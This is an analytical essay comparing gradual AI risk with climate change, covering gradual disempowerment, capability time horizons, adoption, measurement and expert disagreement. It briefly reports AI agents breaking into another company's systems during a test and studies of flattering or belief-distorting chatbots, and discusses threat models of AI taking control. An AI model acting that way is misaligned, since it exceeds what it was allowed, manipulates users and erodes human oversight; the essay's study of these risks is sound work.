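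Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, forged videos have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

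Damage from AI could build up over many years and then lead to a quick collapse that people might not see coming. Suppose a hypothetical country can absorb a shock of size 100, its growing dependence on AI lowers that limit by 5 a year, and a shock of size 40 hits every five years. The country survives the first two shocks because its limit is still 75 and then 50. By year fifteen the limit is 25, and the third shock causes a collapse. People who judged the country's strength by the shocks it had survived would have been most confident just before the third one.

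One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing the worldwide economic disruption from Covid-19. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and recommends monitoring and computer simulations, but does not say at what level the accumulated damage becomes critical.

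### Losing influence without a collapse

Institutions could also gradually stop serving people without ever breaking down. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this possibility in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because all three depend on human work and thought.
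3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where an institution already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
5. Problems in one area spread to the others. A company can use its wealth to influence laws, for example, and then use those laws to become wealthier.
6. If all three drift away from what people want, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

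The argument depends most on the second step. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of America's GDP pays for labour and that consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the economy consists largely of people working for other people. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive, while one funded by oil revenue needs them less and is often less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also replaced its police and soldiers with machines, it would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order.

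Companies and governments hand work to AI because competitors that do so would otherwise overtake them, so none of this requires an AI system to seek power. The obvious remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a state that no longer relies on their work or taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable of their own, but they quote one from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He puts the chance that humanity gradually hands control to AI in a way that leads to extinction at 50%. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. This is one person's estimate, but it illustrates how short a "gradual" process could be. For comparison, 25 years passed between the IPCC's first report and the Paris Agreement.

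### Whether people could respond in time

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, doubts that everyone would lose influence, because people who no longer earn wages may still own shares and governments can tax whatever AI earns. The notes consider it more likely that a small group of owners and officials becomes extremely powerful. They treat this as about ten times more likely than every human losing influence even though AI systems do what people intend.

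In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that property and taxes are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Formal power can also become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how it is used. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose power gradually. Charles I was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. If that history is a guide, power would pass to AI through abrupt, violent events, as in the decisive hypothesis.

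The notes also suggest leaving the problem for later. By the time a sudden takeover becomes apparent, it may be too late to stop, but a gradual loss of influence gives people years to study what is happening and respond, with powerful AI to help them. Climate change is a discouraging precedent for this plan, because governments had decades to study the problem and still did too little, even when the evidence was clear. The ozone treaty is a more encouraging precedent, but it came when producers of ozone-depleting chemicals had begun to see a profit in replacing them.

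AI might help people deal with the risks it creates, a possibility with no equivalent in the climate record. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit answers that advanced AI will probably belong to companies and governments, whose priorities weaker AI will already have changed. For example, a clerk who suspects that the benefits office relies too heavily on its software might have to ask that software for advice. Kulveit concedes that gradual disempowerment matters most if people don't suddenly lose control of AI first.

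### The growth of AI capability

How much time people have to respond depends on how fast three things grow: what AI models can do (capability), how much people and organisations use them (adoption), and the resulting damage (harm). In a benefits office, for example, a model might be able to decide claims in 2026, managers might let it do so in 2030, and the clerks might have lost the skill to decide claims themselves by 2040.

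METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve to the model's success rate:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 200-fold increase, or one doubling every four and a half months.

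The doubling time depends on the trend's starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months.

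The faster pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have recently been putting much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that they can't keep increasing its share of the budget as quickly once that share is sizeable.

The measurements can't yet settle this. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already called the task set nearly saturated. METR also warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure some models late or skip them. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, but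 if horizons double every four months, growth makes up that difference in about six weeks.

### The spread of AI through workplaces

Adoption is growing much more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. A firm can count as a user even if it uses AI very little. Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank talk, reports that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Those figures predate most of today's AI agents, so the share of hours is probably higher now.

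Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's effects to remain slow even if its capabilities continue to advance rapidly. They call this view "AI as normal technology", meaning that AI will spread as electricity and other powerful technologies did. They predict that the largest economic and social effects will occur "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, an essay examining their argument.

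Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limit on speed. Factory owners had to reorganise their factories before they benefited much from electricity. Self-driving cars took decades because developers needed experience on real roads before they could expand safely, and that experience came slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates their case, adds that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

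Another of their examples shows that an obstacle can also disappear quickly. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. Then in August 2025, GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use such a model, and use of these models rose sharply without users having to learn anything new.

The argument from slow adoption applies mainly to the economy. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. For misuse, they argue instead that society can strengthen its defences. They also write in their guide that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That is hard to reconcile with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during one of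 OpenAI's own tests.

Gradual AI risk depends mostly on adoption. A benefits office can become dependent on software only after installing it, and even then its experienced clerks may take years to retire. This kind of AI harm is the most likely to develop at a speed comparable to climate change.

### AI that does AI research

AI may speed up its own development by taking over the work of AI researchers. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. Scott Alexander, one of its writers, considers self-improving AI central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters much less, because many obstacles are outside the technology, so a better technical design won't remove them.

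In their guide, written in 2025, they also considered the field nowhere near this kind of self-improvement. That judgement looks weaker now. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though the ratings were made by Anthropic's own models. The independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

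Even if AI research accelerates, the effect on adoption will depend on why organisations have been slow to adopt AI. If they hesitate because the software is unreliable or awkward to use, better models will help. An agent that can work with an office's existing forms and databases, as a new clerk would, requires less reorganisation than one that needs new systems. But better models won't change union contracts or laws that require a human signature. People would have to change those, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push them to do so.

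The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes three plausible outcomes for AI progress by 2030: it slows or levels off, continues at about its current rate, or accelerates dramatically, perhaps because AI contributes to AI research.

Forecasts of when AI will match people across most kinds of work vary widely. In July 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts, assuming it happens before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the institute's more demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

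### The cost of a late response

A slow harm can still require an early response if it accumulates. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, according to the IPCC's 2021 assessment, and the world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. Delaying a programme of cuts by ten years therefore adds about 400 billion tonnes and 0.18°C of warming. That warming would remain for centuries, even if emissions later fell to zero.

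The harm from delay builds less evenly with AI than with climate change. If clerks in the benefits office have merely stopped reading files, their manager can tell them to start again. But once the last clerk who knows the work has retired, nobody is left to train new ones. Delay might therefore do little harm for ten years and a great deal in the eleventh, and the manager may not know in advance when that year will come.

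The response to AI has been fairly quick by historical standards. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first scientific warning. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for high-risk systems are now due to apply in December 2027, less than seven years later. But AI capabilities can change a great deal in that time. The Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

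METR's time horizon would double 12 times in the 79 months from proposal to duties if it doubled every 196 days, or about 20 times if it doubled every four months. The true figure is probably in between, because the faster pace began only in the last few years. The table shows how much the horizon would grow during the sixteen-month postponement, from August 2026 to December 2027. The calculation assumes that each trend continues unchanged, so it is not a forecast.

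| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth in a year | Growth during the postponement |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 3.6-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 4 months (readings from mid-2026) | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 17-fold | 44-fold |

A 16-fold longer horizon does not mean 16 times as much harm. The high-risk duties concern how organisations use AI, so adoption is the more relevant measure. If the share of American firms using AI continues to rise by four percentage points every eight months, it will rise by eight points in sixteen months. Europe may differ, but if a rule about AI in benefits offices arrived sixteen months late, most of the clerks there could still be in their jobs. The same delay could be far more serious for a rule meant to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, because a single user might be enough to cause the harm.

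### Sudden change in the climate

The contrast between slow climate change and fast AI is also too simple, because parts of the climate system have tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change reinforces itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air at lower altitudes, which makes it melt faster. Past a certain point, it would keep shrinking even without further warming.

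David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2022 that several of these thresholds probably lie near 1.5°C of warming, though with wide ranges. The change that follows crossing a threshold can be fast or slow. They estimated that tropical coral reefs would die off within about ten years, while the Greenland ice sheet would take thousands of years to disappear.

With Greenland, people could lose the chance to prevent the harm long before they saw most of it. Similarly, the benefits office may seem to run as usual when its last experienced clerk retires, and the first serious failure might come ten years later. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, however, the final collapse follows the trigger quickly, as with the reefs. Both climate change and AI can combine a slow build-up with a sudden loss, so a slow trend doesn't prove that people can wait until the damage is obvious.

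### Noticing sooner and having less time to learn

Several explanations for underreaction to climate change would apply less to fast-moving AI. A quantity that doubles every four months quickly outgrows people's sense of what is normal, even as that sense adjusts, and people discount a harm five years away much less than one fifty years away. Fast change also produces incidents soon enough for the people in charge to react. After the break-ins of July 2026, AI companies suspended some of their work within weeks, whereas legislation usually takes years.

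But experience goes out of date faster when models change quickly. Suppose researchers follow a group of clerks for three years to see how working with AI affects them. If capability doubles every four months, the models on sale when the study ends will be nine doublings ahead of those the clerks started with. The software's measured error rates would be of little use by then, but the findings on how quickly clerks forget how to do their work would stay useful longer, because people's memories don't change with each new model.

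## What can be measured and how far experts agree

Climate scientists have had decades to learn from their data, most of which does not depend on how worried anyone feels. People on Twitter stopped remarking on unusual weather after it had recurred for a few years, but thermometers kept recording it. We do not yet have comparable instruments for measuring gradual AI risk. Experts also disagree much more about AI than about the climate, which makes it harder to say how worried people ought to be.

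### From tonnes to degrees

The oceanographer Charles David Keeling began continuous measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in 1958, when the level was below 320 parts per million. In April 2026 it averaged about 431. Rock-Torcivia (2026) explains in *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* why scientists trust these measurements. The observatory is more than 11,000 feet above sea level and samples air that has mixed over thousands of miles of ocean, so local pollution hardly affects it. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography and the US agency NOAA each take measurements there with their own instruments. The level peaks every May and then falls as northern plants grow, but the cycle is regular enough that the long-term rise is easy to see. A budget proposal for 2027 would cut the observatory's funding.

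Temperature is noisier. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) puts the warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s at 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. Natural variation partly hid the warming between 1998 and 2012, and opponents of climate policy called this a pause, although the oceans kept warming.

Warming rises almost linearly with cumulative CO2 emissions, by 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, with an IPCC likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2 for the year, including those from deforestation. The year's CO2 emissions will therefore warm the planet by 0.45 × 0.0433, or about 0.02°C, with a likely range of 0.012 to 0.027°C. That is too little to feel or to detect with a thermometer from one year to the next, but fifty years of emissions at this level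 would add about 1°C.

The line also fits the past. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of CO2 between 1850 and 2019, which at that rate would cause 1.08°C of warming, almost exactly what was observed. The fit is partly luck, because other greenhouse gases have added warming while particles from air pollution have offset some of it.

The same link lets scientists calculate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before it reaches a given temperature. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes, or about three and a half years of emissions at the current rate. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) gives 1,035 billion tonnes, or 24 years, for 2°C. Scientists can add emissions from different sources together because a tonne from a Polish power station has the same effect as a tonne from a burning forest in Borneo.

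### The share of a heatwave

A global average doesn't tell a city whether warming caused its heatwave. Scientists answer a slightly different question, which is how much more likely warming made it:

attributable fraction = 1 − p₀/p₁

Here p₁ is the probability of such an event in the world as it is, and p₀ is its probability without human influence on the climate. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) credits the formula to the climate scientist Myles Allen. If warming raises the yearly probability of a heatwave from 1% to 4%, the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Over a thousand years, about 40 such heatwaves would occur in the present climate and 10 without warming, so warming accounts for 30 of the 40. By the same reasoning, warming accounts for 40% of the deaths in the heatwave described earlier, which killed 1,000 people instead of 600.

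Scientists estimate p₀ with climate models, because they cannot observe a world without emissions. Peter Stott and colleagues published the first study of this kind in 2004, on the European heatwave of 2003. As Carbon Brief's *Q&A* describes, they counted how often simulated summers crossed a temperature threshold with and without human influence, and concluded that people had very likely at least doubled the risk. The attributable fraction was therefore very likely at least a half.

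The attributable fraction is sensitive to p₀. If p₁ is 4%, a p₀ of 0.5% gives a fraction of 87.5%, and a p₀ of 2% gives 50%. Past weather does little to narrow down p₀, because extreme events are rare and records are short (Stott, Christidis and colleagues, 2015, *Attribution of extreme weather and climate-related events*). An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 37% chance of not happening in a given century. Climate scientists can make up for this with the physics in their models, but nobody has a model of that quality for an economy or a government.

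### Equivalents for gradual AI harm

The table lists what each of these measurements does and the nearest thing to it for gradual AI harm.

| Role | Climate change | Gradual AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| What people add each year | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Decisions handed over to AI |
| What builds up | Carbon dioxide in the air | Work that nobody can do without the software |
| What changes as a result | Global temperature | People's influence over institutions |
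| Conversion rate | 0.45°C per trillion tonnes | None |
| World without the cause | Climate models | Similar organisations that don't use AI |

Researchers could count the quantities in the first two rows if organisations cooperated. The third has no agreed definition or unit. There may never be a rate for converting one kind of decision into another, because decisions are not interchangeable the way tonnes of carbon dioxide are. For example, letting software choose when to send a reminder letter matters less than letting it stop someone's benefit payments. Computing power is easier to count, but the same chips can forecast the weather or replace clerks, so the amount of computing power doesn't show how it is used.

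The comparison in the last row is possible now but will become harder as AI spreads, because fewer organisations will be without it, and those may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having stronger unions. A government that wanted a fair comparison could draw lots to decide which of its benefits offices get the software first.

With such a comparison, the attribution formula would work for some harms. If offices without the software wrongly refuse 2% of claims and offices with it wrongly refuse 3%, a third of the wrongful refusals in the second group are attributable to the software. But the software could also cut wrongful refusals to 1% while the clerks forgot how to decide claims themselves. The measured harm would then fall even though the gradual risk was growing.

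### Salience, attribution and measurement

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists three obstacles to seeing harm that builds up through repeated use of AI. The position paper has no new data, but its list is useful because climate science overcame two of the three obstacles.

The obstacle they call salience is that gradual harm has no striking moment. A reviewer can inspect a dangerous answer from a chatbot, but there is no single answer to inspect when a user slowly loses confidence in their own judgement. Their example is someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the replies could make it harder for that person to consider other explanations.

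Li and colleagues also think vivid catastrophes attract more concern than gradual harms. That may be true of people who work on AI safety, but it fits the public less well. Americans surveyed by Trippenbach and colleagues said messages about jobs and children were more likely to move them to act than messages about extinction.

It is difficult to attribute changes in people to AI because the cause could run in either direction. If a person becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Attribution is also difficult for institutions, because their results depend on many AI-assisted decisions and on everything else that changed over the same period.

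To measure an effect, researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and averages can mislead them. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users lose three points of well-being, 300 gain one point and the rest don't change. The average change is zero, so a study that reported only the average would miss the 100 users who got worse. Social media may have similarly mixed effects. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and no difference for the rest. Researchers have had about twenty years and billions of users to study, but they still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers.

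Following a person's conversations with an AI system for months also intrudes on their privacy in a way that measuring carbon dioxide does not. It requires collecting intimate details, and the company that runs the system usually holds them.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The dispute over young workers shows how hard it is to tell whether AI is reducing employment, even with excellent data. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an analysis of records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. In their August 2026 update, they reported a gap of 19% but found no widespread displacement of workers.

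The 19% gap compares employment in exposed occupations with employment elsewhere, so it does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. If employment fell from 100 to 89 in exposed occupations and rose from 100 to 110 in others, the gap would be 19%, and nearly half of it would come from growth in the other jobs.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Most jobs that AI can partly do are done at a computer, and most of those can be done from home. Companies that sent staff home in 2020 may have found beginners hard to train at a distance and started hiring experienced people instead. There is some evidence for this. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at one large company received more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates, and that junior engineers benefited most. The delay until late 2022 doesn't rule this out, because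 a hiring boom in 2021 could have hidden the effect.

The two explanations can be tested on jobs that are exposed to AI but have to be done on site, such as receptionist work. Young receptionists should be losing ground if AI is the cause, but not if remote work is. The Stanford economists reported in 2025 that the pattern also appeared in occupations unsuited to remote work, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

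Remote work could still explain part of the gap. If it alone would have produced a gap of 8%, AI's attributable share of the 19% would be 1 − 8/19, or 58%. The 8% is hypothetical, and there is no agreed estimate to replace it. Higher interest rates and job cuts at technology companies that overhired during the pandemic complicate the estimate further. The economists compared workers within the same firms, which removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole firm equally, but not the effect of a firm's decision to cut junior programmers and keep its other entry-level workers.

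The figures also don't measure how much harm has occurred, since the young people may have found other work. For gradual AI risk, it matters more who will be able to check AI's work in 2040 if few people enter these occupations now, and we can't learn that from payroll records.

### What capability scores leave out

AI's capabilities are measured far better than its effects, but a capability score is a poor substitute for a measure of risk because risk also depends on how people use the model. Suppose two benefits offices use the same model, and clerks read every draft it writes in one office but nobody does in the other. The risk differs between the offices even though the model's score is the same.

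More carbon dioxide always means more warming, but a better score for an AI model can mean either more harm or less. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, which helps applicants, but it also gives clerks less reason to check its work, so they may miss the mistakes it still makes.

Capability tests also have a ceiling. On a test where every task takes a person eight hours, METR's time-horizon formula (with β set to 1) gives a success rate of 67% for a model with a 16-hour horizon, 95% for one with a 160-hour horizon, and 99.5% for one with a 1,600-hour horizon. If the test had fifty tasks, the last tenfold increase in horizon would add about two completed tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

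Mistakes in a test further lower the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly. In 2020, when researchers released MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the best model they tried answered 44% correctly. By 2024 leading models scored close to 90%, and a review that year estimated that more than 6% of the questions contained errors. A model could hardly score much higher without giving wrong answers that matched the answer key.

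Developers then move on to a harder test, which starts a new series of scores. Keeling's successors measure the same quantity he did in 1958, on a scale with no maximum, so a reader can compare any two years. No AI test has stayed useful for measuring the most advanced models for even a tenth of that time.

### Measuring dependence

Some researchers have tried to measure dependence directly. The closest to a test of the benefits office case is a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors seem to have lost some of their skill within months, but the study was not randomized, so the later patients may simply have had fewer growths.

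Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), working with the AI company Anthropic, randomly assigned half of a group of 52 programmers to use an AI assistant while learning an unfamiliar coding tool. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The experiment covered a single short task, and it tested how well people learned a new skill, whereas the Polish doctors already had theirs.

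Studies of chatbot users are less clear. Li and colleagues describe a four-week experiment in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of conversation. It found no significant differences in the outcomes it measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but their extra use may have been a symptom of their problems rather than a cause. But in a three-week 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, repeated conversations with a flattering AI changed where people sought advice and left them less satisfied with their dealings with other people.

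Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting users' beliefs or making value judgements on their behalf. Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they became more common over the period studied, and users tended to rate such conversations favourably. At a rate not far below one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of severe cases daily. The researchers could see only the conversations, not what users did next.

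All of these measure individuals. One candidate measure for whole societies is labour's share of national income, on which Kulveit and colleagues partly base their argument. Many countries have long records of it. But it also changes with trade, union membership and house prices, and by the time AI had clearly lowered it, people might already have lost much of the influence it is meant to indicate.

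### Whether today's harm leads to tomorrow's

Present warming is good evidence of future warming because the same process produces both. Critics deny that this holds for AI. Scott Alexander had mocked the view that AI's future dangers are a distraction from its present harms, comparing it to dismissing future famines because climate change is already causing hurricanes. His 2021 blog post *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* quotes a reader who rejects the comparison. The reader argues that future climate change is present climate change accelerated, but nothing guarantees that narrow AI, built for one kind of task, will lead to superintelligence.

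Alexander replies that the line between narrow and general AI is not sharp. A Go program can only play Go, but the learning method behind it also produced programs that mastered chess and shogi, and later methods produced programs that play video games, write and make art. He expects the range of tasks to keep widening until it includes acting in the world towards long-term goals, though he concedes that this may need breakthroughs. Five years later, the range has widened much as he expected, with single systems that write software, draft legal letters and work for hours as agents.

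His reply shows that abilities are continuous, but not that harms are. A biased parole formula is no evidence that a machine will seize power, even if one kind of software gradually develops into the other. The incidents that count as evidence of sudden AI risk are small versions of the feared event, such as the break-ins of July 2026.

Gradual AI risk is closer to the climate case. If an office hands half its decisions to AI and later hands over the rest, the second step is the same kind of change as the first. But no physical law makes this continue. The office can reverse course while someone still knows how to do the work, and AI use may level off well below a dangerous level. Present dependence on AI is therefore evidence that dependence will grow, but it is weaker evidence than present warming is for further warming.

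Others say it is too early to worry. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared fear of dangerous AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) repeat a well-known reply that a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there, because companies already spend huge sums on making AI more capable.

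### How far experts agree

Experts hardly disagree about the cause of global warming. John Cook and colleagues (2013) examined the summaries of almost 12,000 climate papers and found that, of those that took a position, 97% agreed that people were causing the warming. In a 2021 review of more recent papers, the figure was above 99%.

AI researchers are much more divided. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They agreed more about slower harms. More than half thought that each of six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and growing inequality, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The survey is nearly three years old, so opinions may have changed.

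Discussion doesn't necessarily lead people to agree. In a project published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 experts and skilled forecasters debate AI for weeks. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. By comparison, the top of the IPCC's likely range for warming per tonne of CO2 is 2.3 times the bottom.

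That comparison is a little unfair to AI research, because it sets the probability of a catastrophe against a physical quantity. Experts would probably also disagree widely about the probability that climate change will cause civilisation to collapse. But climate scientists, unlike AI researchers, agree on the steps that come before such a judgement.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined exactly where people disagree about AI. They used three AI models to break down the arguments of guests interviewed on the Lex Fridman podcast into individual premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Current facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39%.

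One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent system. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people may not state their real reasons. But if Koçak and colleagues are right, better measurements of present AI would settle less than one might hope, because the two sides already accept mostly the same facts. In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the basic disagreements were about forecasts, and time should resolve some of those. Values and definitions seemed to matter more than usual only in the debate about AI companions, and the sample was too small to be sure.

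### Disagreement and precaution

Expert estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 170, so they give no agreed benchmark for judging whether people are underreacting. People who ignore the IPCC disagree with nearly everyone who has studied climate change, but people who give little thought to AI catastrophe agree with the sceptical forecasters. Critics who call such people mistaken first have to show that the worried group is right.

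Governments still have to decide what to do, and doubt about the size of a risk is not a reason to treat it as zero. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and a safety measure that costs 10 would halve its probability. The measure is worth half of the probability times 1,000:

| Estimated probability | Value of the measure | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (worried group) | 100 | Yes |
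| 0.12% (sceptical group) | 0.6 | No |
| 10.1% (equal weight to both) | 50 | Yes |
| 1.1% (one part worried, nineteen parts sceptical) | 5.6 | No |

Someone who can't tell which group is right and gives their estimates equal weight should pay for the measure, because the higher estimate dominates the average. The case for precaution is stronger if the harm would be irreversible, since a government can later abandon an unnecessary rule.

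The last row shows the limit of this reasoning, which depends on how much credence the pessimists deserve. Without some standard for judging that, anybody could justify any expense by describing a large enough disaster. Precaution also has downsides, such as delaying a medicine that AI would have helped to find.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy treat "we are unsure, so don't worry" as an error. They are right that uncertainty doesn't justify calm, but it doesn't justify alarm either, and in their survey they focus more on rebutting sceptics than on weighing the sceptics' arguments. Their argument is strongest for measures that cause little disruption. For example, a benefits office that tests each January whether its clerks can manage without the software loses a week's convenience but learns something whether or not the sceptics are right.

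### Warnings that failed

People cite climate change as a precedent because the warnings proved right. By contrast, in *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever governments did. Famines killed millions that decade, including in Bangladesh and Cambodia, but not hundreds of millions. World food production grew faster than the population, partly because farmers in Asia adopted new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice. Someone who dismissed both Ehrlich and the climate scientists in 1970 without weighing the evidence would have been right about Ehrlich and wrong about the climate scientists.

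Studying only the warnings that came true makes ignoring a warning look more foolish than it was at the time. A fair test would list all serious warnings of slow catastrophe and count how many came true. The count is difficult because a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards. The warning about ozone depletion would look like one if scientists had not measured the chemistry. Experts still dispute whether the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, was a false alarm. Programmers fixed much of it before 2000, but countries that did less also had few problems.

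In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They judged only four to be clear false alarms, including the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu. This suggests that governments seldom act on a warning without good reason. It is little help in estimating how often warnings are wrong, because the list covers only alarms that critics said had led to unnecessary rules, which leaves out Ehrlich's prediction of famine.

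The famine forecast also differed from the climate forecasts in ways that were visible beforehand. Climate scientists relied on physics that does not change when people respond to it. Ehrlich had to assume that farmers and plant breeders would not respond enough, though breeders had been working on the new wheat since the 1940s. Forecasts of gradual AI risk depend on how offices, voters and companies respond, so in this respect they resemble the famine forecast more than the climate forecasts.

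Forecasts of gradual AI harm would be easier to judge if they included dates and quantities. Researchers can score James Hansen's 1988 projections because he gave temperatures for particular years. Someone who expects benefits offices to lose the ability to work unaided could say now what share of them will fail the January test in 2036. Andrew Critch's estimate of the chance of extinction also has dates, but no one could score it after an extinction.
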